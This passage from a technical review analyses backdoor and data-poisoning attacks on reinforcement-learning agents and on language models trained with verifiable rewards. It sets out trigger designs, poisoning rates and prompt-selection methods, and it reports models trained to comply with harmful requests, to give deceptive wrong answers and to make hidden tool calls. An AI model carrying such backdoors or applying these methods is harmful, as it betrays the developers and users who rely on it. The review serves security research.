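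The same three researchers retested both attacks in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, this time keeping every altered reward within the range of the normal rewards seen so far. Under this limit, SleeperNets reached 100% in the Atari game Breakout but only 56% in Q*bert, 11% in Pacman and 0% in Frogger. It reached 100% in all four games without the limit, in tests that Rathbun and colleagues report in their later paper on Daze.

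The general condition above explains much of this pattern. In Breakout the target action was to do nothing, and a player can often stand still for several steps without harm, so a small bonus can offset any loss. In Frogger the target action was to move down, which at the wrong moment can end the attempt immediately, and a small bonus can't make up for that.

Forcing the agent's actions does not help here, because it changes how often the agent tries the target action but not the action's value. Suppose the attacker in the single-decision game forces each of the two actions half the time. The average value of the decision is then 50, so the target action has an advantage of −49 and the ordinary action has an advantage of +49. Every forced trial gives the agent more evidence against the target action.

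Two of the capped experiments fit this account. When the researchers tripled the share of triggered steps from 0.1% to 0.3%, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 46% to 0% in Frogger and from 43% to 11% in Pacman. The success rate of TrojDRL, which used forced actions here, fell by similar amounts. If the agents had only lacked practice, more triggers should have helped. But the results varied a lot between runs, especially in Pacman, and in Q*bert both attacks did better with more triggers.

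### Making good outcomes seem to follow the target action

Q-Incept, the ICML paper's attack, changes which outcomes appear to follow the target action. The attacker trains a separate network on the agent's experience to estimate how good each action was. After an episode, the attacker chooses steps at random, favoring those where the agent's action was much better or much worse than average, and adds the trigger to them. Where the action was good, the attacker also replaces it in the record with the target action. Triggered steps now recorded with the target action get the highest normal reward, and the other triggered steps get the lowest.

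In the example, the agent takes the ordinary action and goes on to earn rewards worth 99. The altered record shows the trigger, the target action, an immediate reward of 1 and then the same 99, for a total of 100. The ordinary action under the trigger is worth at most 99. One extra point is enough because both actions now appear to lead to the same later rewards.

The researchers prove that this kind of attack can achieve the same two objectives as SleeperNets, a reliable backdoor and normal behavior when the trigger is absent, while keeping rewards within their normal range. Their proof assumes that the target action always leads where the best action would. A real attacker can only estimate which action is best, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover the attack they tested.

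The table gives success rates with capped rewards, averaged over five runs. CAGE-2 simulates defending a computer network, and the target action was again to do nothing.

| Task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
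| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.06% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The researchers also ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without overwriting any actions, keeping its choice of steps and its rewards, and the success rate stayed below 5%. Overwriting gives the agent an extra example of the target action, as forcing would, and also makes the action look more rewarding, so this ablation alone doesn't show which effect mattered. TrojDRL's forced actions gave the agent many examples with their true consequences, but it reached only 5.6%. The false consequences created by overwriting therefore seem to have made the difference. Doubling the share of altered steps to 2% didn't help TrojDRL or SleeperNets, and neither rose above 6%.

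Highway Merge was hard even for Q-Incept. The task has no negative rewards, so the attacker cannot penalize the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode and all further reward. Agents also learn the task quickly, which leaves the attacker's network little time to learn which actions are good. Starting the attacker with a fully trained network raised the success rate from 62% to 93%, so much of the remaining difficulty had come from poor value estimates.

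### Whether a rewritten record is a demonstration

Q-Incept can arguably be treated as an attack on the reward signal. The learning algorithm would still discourage the target action if the recorded outcome was not good, so the agent doesn't simply copy that action. The target action never takes place in the game, so one could say the attacker has only credited a real outcome to the wrong action.

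But an overwritten entry works like a demonstration, because it pushes the agent toward the target action even if the agent has never chosen it. In most of the tasks, Q-Incept overwrote the action in about half of the steps it altered, and on CAGE-2 the share rose to about 87% by the end of training. Q-Incept therefore isn't a reward-only attack, and its success with capped rewards doesn't show what rewards alone could do.

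A rewritten record is arguably a stronger kind of demonstration than a forced action because it hides the move's real consequences from the agent. When the attacker forces a move, the agent experiences those consequences and may learn that the move is bad.

### Whether the attacker needs to alter actions

The papers seem to disagree about whether an attacker needs to alter the agent's actions. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues concluded that this is unnecessary, since changing only observations and rewards can produce a reliable backdoor. Ma and colleagues called altering actions crucial for agents with continuous actions, and Q-Incept depends on it even though all its tasks have a fixed list of actions. According to *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, changing observations and rewards in less than 1% of steps is sufficient, but altering actions also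 helps when the target action is rare.

Accounting for limits on rewards resolves most of the conflict. The proofs behind the 2024 conclusion allow rewards of any size. If rewards are capped, the single-decision game is a counterexample, and the attack fails there even when the attacker can force actions. Ma and colleagues were concerned with exploration, which is a separate reason to alter actions, whether or not rewards are capped.

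Earlier theory had also found that limits on reward size matter. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who sits between the learner and its environment and wants to impose a whole policy, without any trigger. They proved that if rewards can take any value, altering rewards is enough to impose any policy on any learner that meets a standard efficiency requirement. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, there are tasks where altering only rewards fails and tasks where altering only actions fails, but altering both always succeeds. The total amount of tampering grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

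Their combined attack makes the alternatives look no better than the target action, whereas Q-Incept makes the target action look as good as the best alternative. Whenever the learner chooses another action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner attributes the result to its own choice. In the single-decision game, it would choose the profitable action and see the game end with a reward of 0. Under both attacks, the target action and the alternative appear to have the same future, so a small difference in immediate reward can decide between them.

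The attack also shows that an attacker can alter actions without demonstrating the target behavior. TrojDRL's agents recorded forced moves as their own choices, but the learner in Rangi and colleagues' attack records the action it originally chose. It therefore receives no example of the target action and still has to choose that action itself.

The results for backdoors fit together as follows.

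| Situation | What was enough |
|---|---|
| The agent often tries the target action, with no cap on rewards | Altered rewards (SleeperNets, six tasks) |
| The agent often tries it, rewards are capped, and it costs little | Altered rewards (SleeperNets in Breakout) |
| Rewards are capped and the target action costs a lot | Altered rewards and a rewritten record (Q-Incept on CAGE-2) |
| The agent rarely tries the target action | Altered rewards and forced actions, with mixed success (UNIDOOR on simulated robots) |

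### Tasks that resist cheap reward poisoning

The counterexamples show that altering rewards sometimes fails. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for one class of tasks, linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, each combination of state and action has a list of numerical features, and both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those features. The attacker again wants to impose a whole policy, and the test determines whether this is possible with a total change to rewards that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

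The test finds the largest margin ε by which altered rewards could make the target policy's action better than every alternative in every state the policy visits. The altered reward weights must stay within a fixed size, and the target actions must keep their normal rewards, so the attacker can stop changing rewards once the learner behaves as intended. If the largest ε is positive, an attack can succeed with a small total change to the rewards. If it is zero or negative, the task is "intrinsically robust", and a successful attack needs a total change that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

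In a linear process, the features can make an attack impossible. Suppose the features of the target action are exactly the average of the features of two other actions. The value of the target action must then be the average of the other two values, so it can never be higher than both. Larger rewards wouldn't help, because any change that raises the target action's value also raises the value of at least one of the other two.

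The result concerns only incentives. A cheap attack is defined for learners guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy over time, so the definition assumes that exploration works. The result also covers the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, where the best achievable margin is −0.1.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three standard control tasks. They trained linear descriptions of each task and collected 100 that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust. One of the target policies made a simulated cheetah run backwards. The learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases on the vulnerable descriptions, while the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases on the robust ones.

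The prediction is therefore good but not perfect outside the theory. It also applies to the learned description rather than to the task itself, since the same task could be classified as vulnerable in one training run and robust in another. A neural network that keeps learning new features may not stay within the limits of any one description. The experiments also don't include a trigger. One could treat triggered observations as additional states and test whether the features let rewards favor the target action there without changing the best action elsewhere.

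### Altered rewards alone in continuous control

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a backdoor that needed even less access than a reward-only attack allows. The attacker changes only the stored rewards and doesn't insert the trigger during training, because the trigger is an unusual state the agent sometimes reaches on its own, such as a particular posture of a simulated robot. The target action is a fixed set of motor commands that makes the robot fall.

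The attacker trains one network to choose the reward changes and another to estimate the resulting values, and uses them to search for the smallest changes that make the target action better than the alternatives by a chosen margin. Since an action's value includes later rewards, the attacker can spread the changes over many states instead of making them all at the triggered step. The method penalizes large changes but sets no hard cap.

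In Hopper, the agent's score fell by 82% with the trigger and by 2% without it. In Walker2D, a two-legged task, it fell by 71% with the trigger and by 5% without it. These results are for selected margins. With other settings, the score without the trigger fell by as much as 23% in Hopper and 26% in Walker2D.

CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, shows the effect of incentive more directly. As Zhang and colleagues raised the margin from 0.01 to 4, the drop in the triggered score grew steadily from 5% to 71%, while the normal score never fell by more than 3%. The relation was less regular on the two robots. In another CartPole comparison, three simpler ways of altering the rewards also installed strong backdoors. One of them gave the maximum reward for the target action and the minimum for any other. Exploration is easy in CartPole, which has only two actions.

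The robot results are weaker evidence that reward alone can teach a specific continuous action. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agent's score dropped, not how often it took the target action, and many wrong movements would make a robot fall. They acknowledge that such failures are relatively easy to induce and that a structured goal, such as redirecting the agent to another task, would be a better test. The target commands also lie at the ends of their ranges, which may make them easier to hit by chance.

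Other attempts to reward exact continuous actions did badly. In the Daze paper, Rathbun and colleagues adapted SleeperNets by making its bonus depend on the distance from the target action. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the adapted attack succeeded in 0% of triggered states in Reacher, 3% in Half Cheetah and 7.5% in Hopper, even though its rewards had no cap. They suggest that reward attacks may need a different adaptation to continuous actions. The guarantees about the best policy did not extend to the policies these agents learned.

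### Changing the consequences instead of the rewards

Daze, the simulator attack that punishes the agent with random moves for ignoring the target action, deals with the incentive problem without observing the rewards. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator removes the trigger without advancing the task and lets the agent choose again. As in Q-Incept, the agent therefore never experiences the target action's real consequences during training, however harmful they would be after deployment.

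Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is also optimal in the unaltered task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, which holds for most tasks of practical interest. Capping rewards does not stop Daze, because the attack uses only normal rewards. On four Atari games, Daze succeeded 98% to 99.9% of the time. Two physical robots trained in altered simulators also showed the target behavior when the trigger was present.

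The size of the penalty mattered more than the number of triggers. In Hopper, with 1% of steps triggered, the success rate rose from 40% to 96% when the researchers made the period of random control 16 times as long for a given error. At one of the stronger settings, the success rate stayed between 86% and 94% as the share of triggered steps varied from 0.25% to 2%. A longer penalty also distinguishes more finely between near and distant misses, so part of the improvement may have come from better guidance toward the target action.

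The share of training steps that agents spent under random control roughly measures how hard the target action was to find. It was 0.12% to 0.23% in the Atari games. It was 0.19% in Reacher, whose robot takes two motor commands at each step, 0.3% in Hopper, which takes three, and 2.0% in Half Cheetah, which takes six. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the larger range of actions that the agent has to search.

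## Verifiable rewards: 200 poisoned prompts and the examples inside them

The strongest evidence that reward training can install backdoors comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. Guo and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, backdoored five language models by adding 200 prompts to the training data, about 2% of the total, without changing the checking program. Developers take training problems from outside sources, and an attacker can tamper with those. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO with verifiable rewards "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", but that covers only preference labels, which the pipeline does not contain.

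The attack doesn't isolate the effect of reward, though, because the poisoned prompts contained worked examples, and Guo and colleagues picked prompts on which other models already sometimes succeeded.

### How a math checker comes to reward harmful answers

Each poisoned prompt contains an ordinary training problem and a harmful request. The trigger is a long block of instructions, with two worked examples, that steers the model toward either answering everything or refusing everything. A refusal therefore leaves the problem unsolved and gets no reward from the checker. A response that complies with the harmful request usually solves the problem too, and gets a reward of 1 if the solution is right.

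Because of this difference, compliant responses score above their group's average and refusals score below it, so GRPO trains the model to comply. The checker has no information about harmfulness and rewards compliance only because compliant responses include a correct answer.

A response that solved the problem and declined the harmful request would also earn a reward of 1, so the target behavior only ties for the highest reward. The attack works only if the model seldom produces the harmless response. The two worked examples probably help the attack, since neither shows such a response. Guo and colleagues don't report how often their models responded this way.

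### Results on five models

The clean training data consisted of about 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding tasks. With eight responses per prompt and five epochs, the 200 poisoned prompts produced 8,000 triggered responses. Guo and colleagues then tested the models on harmful requests from the public collections JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The table gives the attack success rates for models trained on math.

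| Model | Before training | After clean training | After training with 200 poisoned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

On science and code, the final rates were between 60% and 76%. Across all fifteen combinations of model and task, the rate rose by an average of about 55 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, it rose from 22.5% to 84.2% on math. The poisoned prompts didn't interfere with ordinary learning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.0% on math tests after poisoned training and 64.7% after clean training.

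The amount of clean data hardly mattered. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the poisoned prompts alone gave a success rate of 66.5%, almost the same as with 8,000 clean problems added. This is probably because math problems, unlike the clean data in Rando and Tramèr's RLHF experiments, don't teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

The backdoored models appeared to stay safe without the trigger, although in the two-parameter sketch earlier in the report, a behavior that nothing penalizes on ordinary prompts spreads to them at half speed. Guo and colleagues found little change in their safety score for ordinary prompts, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 35.0 at the start, 33.5 after clean training and 33.2 after poisoned training. But this score combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, so a model that became more compliant in general could lose points on one part and gain them on the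 other. The paper's tables don't give the backdoored models' success rates on the same harmful requests without the trigger, which would show whether the behavior had spread. The trigger was also long and odd, which may have made it easy for the models to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

### What the success rates count

Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. A model can score high on this measure while refusing most of the time. If every response to every request had an independent 13% chance of being harmful, the attack would reach the 67% success rate reported for Qwen2.5-7B. The real rate per response is probably higher, because some requests draw harmful responses much more often than others. The model's mean harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35. Rando and Tramèr used a much stricter test, with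 a single greedy response to each prompt.

The starting rates in the table also seem to understate how often the untrained models give harmful responses when the trigger is present. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table's 13.9% matches the average over the three collections *without* the trigger. When Guo and colleagues added the trigger to the same requests, the untrained model gave harmful responses to 18.0%, 31.0% and 21.4% of them, or 23.5% on average. The trigger text therefore adds about 10 points before training. Reward training then raised the average on these tests to about 65%, which is still a large effect, but the model already showed this behavior fairly often under the trigger.

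### How the prompts supplied exploration

GRPO also used groups of eight, so these base rates can be used to estimate how often exploration would produce a harmful response. If the poisoned training prompts had been like the test requests, about 235 of the 1,000 triggered groups would have contained a harmful response without any learning, far more than the roughly 35 that models typically needed in the puzzle experiments.

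Other methods also elicit harmful compliance easily. Guo and colleagues used an existing method to rewrite requests persuasively, and Qwen2.5-7B, with its parameters unchanged, gave at least one harmful response to between 62% and 84% of the requests.

According to Guo and colleagues, simply telling a model to comply during training often made it refuse more firmly. Their instructions and worked examples avoid this. One example shows a response to a harmless request and the other shows a refusal. Neither contains a harmful answer, so the model learns the form of the wanted response from them but has to produce the harmful content itself. That makes them weaker than the triggered examples in an SFT attack, but they still give the model a pattern for the response that earns the reward, so this isn't a reward-only attack. The published ablations all keep the examples, so they don't show how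 much the attack depends on them.

The ablations test how Guo and colleagues selected the prompts. Since an attacker may not know which model a developer will train, they tried candidate prompts on several Llama 3 models of different sizes. They counted a response as a success only if it was harmful and solved the problem. They kept the 200 candidates whose outcomes varied most from one response to the next.

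Selecting for varied outcomes is useful because a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal in GRPO. Outcomes vary most at a success rate of 50%, where more than 99% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. The selection therefore avoids requests that models always refuse and requests that need no attack.

The table sets the two ablations beside the untrained model's results under the trigger.

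| Qwen2.5-7B with the trigger | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0% | 31.0% | 21.4% |
| Full attack | 59.0% | 64.5% | 72.0% |
| Without the success filter | 9.3% | 32.8% | 25.8% |
| Without selection for varied outcomes | 42.6% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

Without the success filter, the attack had almost no effect. The success rate fell below the untrained model's on JailbreakBench and rose by only two to four points on the other two collections. Two hundred prompts are therefore enough only if the attacker can find effective ones.

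The filter probably helped to some extent by supplying exploration, but by the rough estimate above, unfiltered prompts should also have produced plenty of harmful responses. The filter also favored prompts on which compliance and reward go together, because a success had to be both harmful and correct. On an unfiltered prompt, the model might solve the problem and sidestep the harmful request, or comply and get a hard problem wrong. In either case, the reward would no longer favor compliance. The ablation removes both benefits at once, so it can't show whether too little exploration or too weak an incentive was the greater obstacle. Measuring how often the unfiltered prompts produced harmful responses during training, and what rewards those responses received, would separate the two.

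### The comparison with SFT and RLHF

Guo and colleagues also planted backdoors through SFT and RLHF for comparison. SFT needed the least data. The in-domain column covers harmful requests like those used in training. The other requests come from AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out harmful tasks with tools, and RedCode-G, which asks for malicious code.

| Training | In-domain success | Success outside the domain | Safety score on ordinary prompts |
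|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 21.7% | 33.6 |
| SFT, 50 examples | 67.4% | 27.4% | 29.3 |
| SFT, 200 examples | 78.8% | 38.9% | 25.5 |
| RLVR, 200 prompts | 68.9% | 81.9% | 32.1 |

Fifty written examples were as effective in-domain as 200 prompts with rewards. This fits the earlier point that an example carries far more information than a score.

Outside the domain, the order is reversed and the gap is wide. Guo and colleagues explain that SFT memorizes particular prompt-response pairs, while reward training amplifies a more general tendency to comply. This is plausible, but the attacks also used different triggers. SFT used a single made-up word, while RLVR used the long set of instructions, which raises compliance even in an untrained model and could do so for any kind of request. The SFT runs also updated only a small set of added parameters. Attributing the gap to the training method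 would require testing both methods with the same trigger. The figures need care because the paper labels the model Qwen2.5-3B but gives the in-domain starting rate it reports elsewhere for the 7B model.

The RLHF attack was the weakest. Guo and colleagues say that an attacker must poison both the reward model and the prompts, and that the resulting signal is still too weak to change the model much. But their setup put the RLHF attack at several disadvantages. It followed Rando and Tramèr's recipe, including a one-word trigger. Unlike the RLVR attack, it had no instructions that encourage compliance, no worked examples and no prompts selected on other models.

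The amounts of data are also hard to compare. Guo and colleagues compare the three methods at 50, 100 and 200 poisoned items, but describe the RLHF poison as a 5% sample of Anthropic's data. If the RLHF runs used at most 200 items, they had less than a tenth of the roughly 2,100 poisoned comparisons at which Rando and Tramèr's attack began to work. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned examples in the SFT stage.

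RLHF, which gave the weak result, was the only one of the three methods without any demonstrations. SFT trains on harmful responses, and the RLVR prompts contain worked examples. One would expect this result if the other two methods relied heavily on demonstrations to install the backdoor. It provides less evidence about whether human preferences or a checking program make safer rewards.

### Short triggers without worked examples

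Guo and colleagues name the long trigger as a limitation of their attack, because a developer looking for it can find it more easily than a single word. Their attack succeeded only in making the model comply with harmful requests in general, and they describe the method as impractical for targets such as misclassifying text or changing its sentiment. Besides marking when the model should misbehave, the long trigger raised the base rate and tied refusal to a lost reward, neither of which a short trigger would do.

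Several other studies remove the examples or shorten the trigger, but each gives the attacker more power in another way. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward can undo safety training without example responses. Models were trained on 64 harmful prompts, and another language model rewarded each answer according to how harmful it was. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 0.6% to 99% in Llama-3-8B and from 0% to 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ten prompts were enough to reach an average of 89% in Llama-3-8B.

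These models had no trigger and misbehaved all the time, so the result isn't a backdoor. But it shows that exploration is a small obstacle for this behavior, even in models that almost never produce a fully harmful answer. The reward's five levels probably helped. A partly harmful answer earned some reward, so the model could improve before it had ever complied fully. When Liu and colleagues first trained a model on harmful examples, it learned faster at the beginning but ended at a similar success rate.

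Liu and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt. Increasing it from 4 to 16 raised success from 84% to 94% in Qwen3-8B, which has strong safety training, but made almost no difference in Llama-3-8B. They infer that better-protected models require more exploration. However, the larger groups also gave the model four times as many responses to learn from, so exploration may not explain the whole gain.

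The closest case to a reward-only backdoor of this kind is *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which adds a short fixed trigger to prompts. It trained a model on 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's data, without example responses. For each prompt, the model generated several pairs of answers, one with the trigger and one without. A safety classifier judged both answers, and the reward favored harmful answers with the trigger and safe ones without it. The table shows the range of results across five collections of harmful requests.

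| Model | Harmful with trigger | Harmful without trigger | Original model, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.9–99.7% | 0.2–12.1% | 0–5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8–100% | 0–7.9% | 5.3–29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 0.5–11.2% | 0.2–7.3% |

Reward can install a jailbreak backdoor with a short trigger and no demonstrations. The broad target is the same as in the Llama 2 experiments, and the success rate is close to 100%, but the attacker's position is different. Ji and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the entire training process and then distributes the finished model. That attacker can write the reward, drop the drift penalty and attach the trigger to a copy of every prompt.

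This control removes most of the incentive problem. With the trigger, a harmful answer earns four points more than a safe one, regardless of the paired answer given without the trigger, and without the trigger a safe answer earns four points more. The incentives on the two kinds of prompt are therefore equally strong and opposite, and the two-parameter sketch predicts a clean separation under that condition.

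It is less clear how exploration first produced harmful answers. Llama-2-7B started with harmful-answer rates close to zero on most of the test collections, but its base rate on the training prompts with the trigger attached may have been quite different. Many prompts in Anthropic's data are milder than the test requests, so they may have provided the early successes. Under the trigger, the reward also increased with answer length, so even a group made up entirely of refusals would contain differences in reward that favored longer answers over curt ones. GRPO could therefore start changing the model before the first harmful answer appeared, which would not be possible with a reward of 1 or 0 for harmfulness alone.

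A short trigger has also made a model give wrong answers. In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give a wrong answer with plausible reasoning whenever an everyday phrase followed a math question. They attached the phrase to half of the training prompts and reversed the reward on those prompts, so that wrong answers earned 1. Before this stage, they used SFT on a small set of the model's own responses (210 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), in which the wrong ones carried the trigger. In one ablation, they left out the SFT.

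| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school math | Wrong with trigger | Correct without trigger | Judged plausible with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.1% | 84.2% | 98.8% |
| Reward only | 98.95% | 85.7% | 0% |
| SFT, then reward | 99.2% | 83.2% | 99.85% |

Reward installed an almost perfect backdoor without any demonstrations, if success is measured only by wrong answers. Wrong answers were easy to find through exploration, since a model trained only on clean rewards still got 14% of these questions wrong. But the triggered responses had collapsed into repeated sentences and random code. Nonsense is reliably wrong, and the reward did not penalize it enough relative to convincing mistakes, even though Shen and colleagues had added rules against the most obvious kinds of nonsense.

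The SFT examples played a different role here than they do when a behavior is rare. They left the rate of wrong answers under the trigger unchanged at 15%, about the same as without the trigger, but they changed which kind of wrong answer reward training then amplified. A demonstration can thus be useful even if the target behavior is already common, because it directs the learner toward one of several behaviors that earn the same reward.

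Making a model give a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker is harder. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used a short common phrase as the trigger, with a poisoning rate of 5%, and trained first on examples and then with GRPO. Its method, which adds extra text after the answer during training, succeeded in 84% to 96% of cases on average, depending on the model. A plain version with the same two stages was erratic. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, its success rate was above 85% in ten and exactly 0% in four.

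Such a split could arise if SFT sometimes left the target answer too rare to appear in groups of four responses. The reward couldn't strengthen the behavior in those runs, but would make it nearly universal in the others. This is a guess, because Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the target answer appeared between the two stages. If SFT already makes the behavior reliable, adding reward may not improve it further. In *SilentCall* (2026), SFT alone taught models to make a hidden tool call, and a further GRPO stage didn't make the trigger more reliable under greedy decoding.

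Demonstrations can also enter during GRPO itself. Some developers spread training across computers they don't control, which exchange the responses they generate. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen showed that malicious participants can pass poisoned responses to the others, with success rates of up to 100% within 50 rounds of training. The honest participants' models learn from text the attacker supplied, so they don't have to find the behavior through exploration.

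None of these studies combines a short trigger with an unmodified checker and prompts that contain no examples. Ji and colleagues' result suggests that the need for exploration might not prevent such an attack if the target is compliance with harmful requests. Giving the model an incentive to comply would be harder, because without instructions that tie the two parts of the prompt together, it could solve the math problem, decline the harmful request and still receive the full reward.

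## Clean rewards acting on a behavior planted earlier

Lai and colleagues trained a model to send each question to an outside server that returns the right answer, a behavior that an ordinary correctness checker would reward. They first taught the behavior with a small number of SFT examples, then ran standard GRPO on clean problems. The attacker changed neither the problems nor the checker during GRPO, although the server had to stay reachable throughout. Because the demonstrations and the rewards came in separate stages, the experiments show fairly clearly what each contributed.

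### Why calling the server paid off

The attack targeted Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The SFT data consisted of exam questions, grade-school math problems and database queries, with the planted examples mixed in. In the reward stage, the model could issue one command per problem. The environment ran it and returned the result before the model wrote its final answer. The prompts mentioned no tools, so Lai and colleagues attribute the tool calls entirely to the planted examples.

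The server held the answers to every problem used in training and testing. In one Qwen3-8B run, accuracy rose from 44% to 97% as the model came to call the server on nearly every problem, so calling it added about half a point of reward. With the drift penalty in these runs (β = 0.04), the earlier formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a call by more than 500,000, which would raise a base rate of 0.1% to above 99%. This figure is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but a weak incentive was clearly not the main obstacle. A real attacker's server would return more wrong answers, which would weaken the incentive.

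### From almost no calls to mostly calls

The unconditional version of the attack has no trigger, so the model is meant to call the server on any question. The models called it in 0% to 0.2% of responses after SFT, but after reward training they did so in 40% to 98% of responses to problems like those in training, and in 13% to 30% of responses to held-out questions from two other collections.

Lai and colleagues repeated the unconditional run on Haiku with three random seeds, each starting from 100 planted examples. In all three runs, the call rate stayed near zero at first and then climbed steeply to between 40% and 65%. The timing and steepness of the climb varied by seed.

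In a version of the attack with a trigger, adding two more collections of training problems to the original five brought Qwen3-8B's rate of calling the server on held-out questions closer to its rate in training. Lai and colleagues credit the greater variety. But the added collections are also very hard, so the model would have failed more often without the server and gained more by calling it. Adding easy problems of new kinds would help separate the two explanations.

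### The delay on Qwen3-8B

In the main unconditional run on Qwen3-8B, the recorded call rate was 0% for the first 144 steps of reward training. It began to climb at about step 160 and was close to 100% by step 300.

Some calls must have occurred earlier, because Lai and colleagues measured a gap between the average advantage of responses with a call and those without one, starting at around step 80. The recorded rates probably came from small samples. In another Qwen3-8B run, every published rate is a multiple of 1/64, and the model produces 64 responses per step (four for each of 16 problems). If the main run was measured the same way every 16 steps, a constant call rate of 0.2% would still produce nine readings of zero in a row about a third of the time.

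The delay is roughly what one would expect from sampling a rare behavior. At a call rate of 0.2%, the model makes about one call every eight steps. Without any learning, about 18 of the 2,304 groups in the first 144 steps would contain a call, and about 38 of the 4,800 groups in 300 steps. The second figure is close to the roughly 35 successful groups that gave even odds in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. Those experiments used far smaller models and different training settings, so the match may be a coincidence.

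A run that started at a higher rate had no long delay. With 500 planted examples and no trigger, Qwen3-8B called the server in about 2% of responses at the start.

| Training step | Responses that called the server | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.2% | 51.6% |
| 48 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| 64 | 28.1% | 57.8% |
| 80 | 53.1% | 79.7% |
| 96 | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| 128 | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 144 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

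The run in the table had finished learning the behavior by a step at which the main run still showed no sign of it. The two runs differed mostly in how long it took for calls to become common enough to measure. After that, the run in the table took about 100 steps to go from 6% to 98%, and the main run took about 140 to go from its first visible rise to nearly 100%.

The table also shows that once the model was sampling the behavior regularly, the odds of a call roughly tripled every 16 steps as the call rate rose from 6% to 94%. At that pace, a run starting from 0.2% would have reached 6% in about 50 steps, much sooner than the main run did. The main run therefore either started well below 0.2% or learned more slowly at first, as one would expect with such a rare behavior.

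The advantages were about as large as expected from the incentive. If the model alone is right 44% of the time and the server is always right, a single call in a group of four should have an average advantage of about 0.9. The measured advantage peaked near 0.9 around step 175. By then many groups probably contained more than one call, so the agreement is only approximate. After step 200, calls were in the majority and the gap narrowed because a correct answer no longer stood out in its group.

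### Adding a trigger

In the other version of the attack, the planted examples include a call to the server only when the prompt contains a trigger. The attacker doesn't have to add the trigger to the reward-training data, because Lai and colleagues chose trigger phrases that already appear in common training problems.

Qwen3-8B's call rate on held-out prompts with the trigger rose from about 1% to 30% during reward training, and it stayed at zero on prompts without the trigger. Haiku reached about 73% with the trigger and about 7% without it. So clean rewards can turn a weak tendency into a working backdoor that is fairly specific to its trigger.

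Surprisingly, the behavior stayed specific to the trigger. The server has the answers to every problem, so calling it earns extra reward on any problem the model would otherwise get wrong, with or without the trigger. The best policy under these rewards would be to call the server every time. Unlike bi-GRPO, this reward stage did not penalize the target behavior when the trigger was absent.

Exploration probably explains this. After SFT, the model occasionally called the server on triggered prompts and almost never on others, so reward could reinforce only the triggered calls. Some of the effect would still spread to ordinary prompts through shared parameters, which may explain Haiku's 7% rate there. If so, longer training could make the behavior less dependent on the trigger, because reward will also reinforce calls on ordinary prompts once the model starts making them. Testing this would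 take a much longer run that tracks the call rates on both kinds of prompts.

The link to the trigger must therefore have come from SFT. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* how clean examples can help create such a link. They fine-tuned an open model on examples of cheating on coding tests, each under a system prompt that encouraged cheating. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned responses under that prompt close to the 7% measured before fine-tuning. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16%. The rate under the ordinary prompt did not change.

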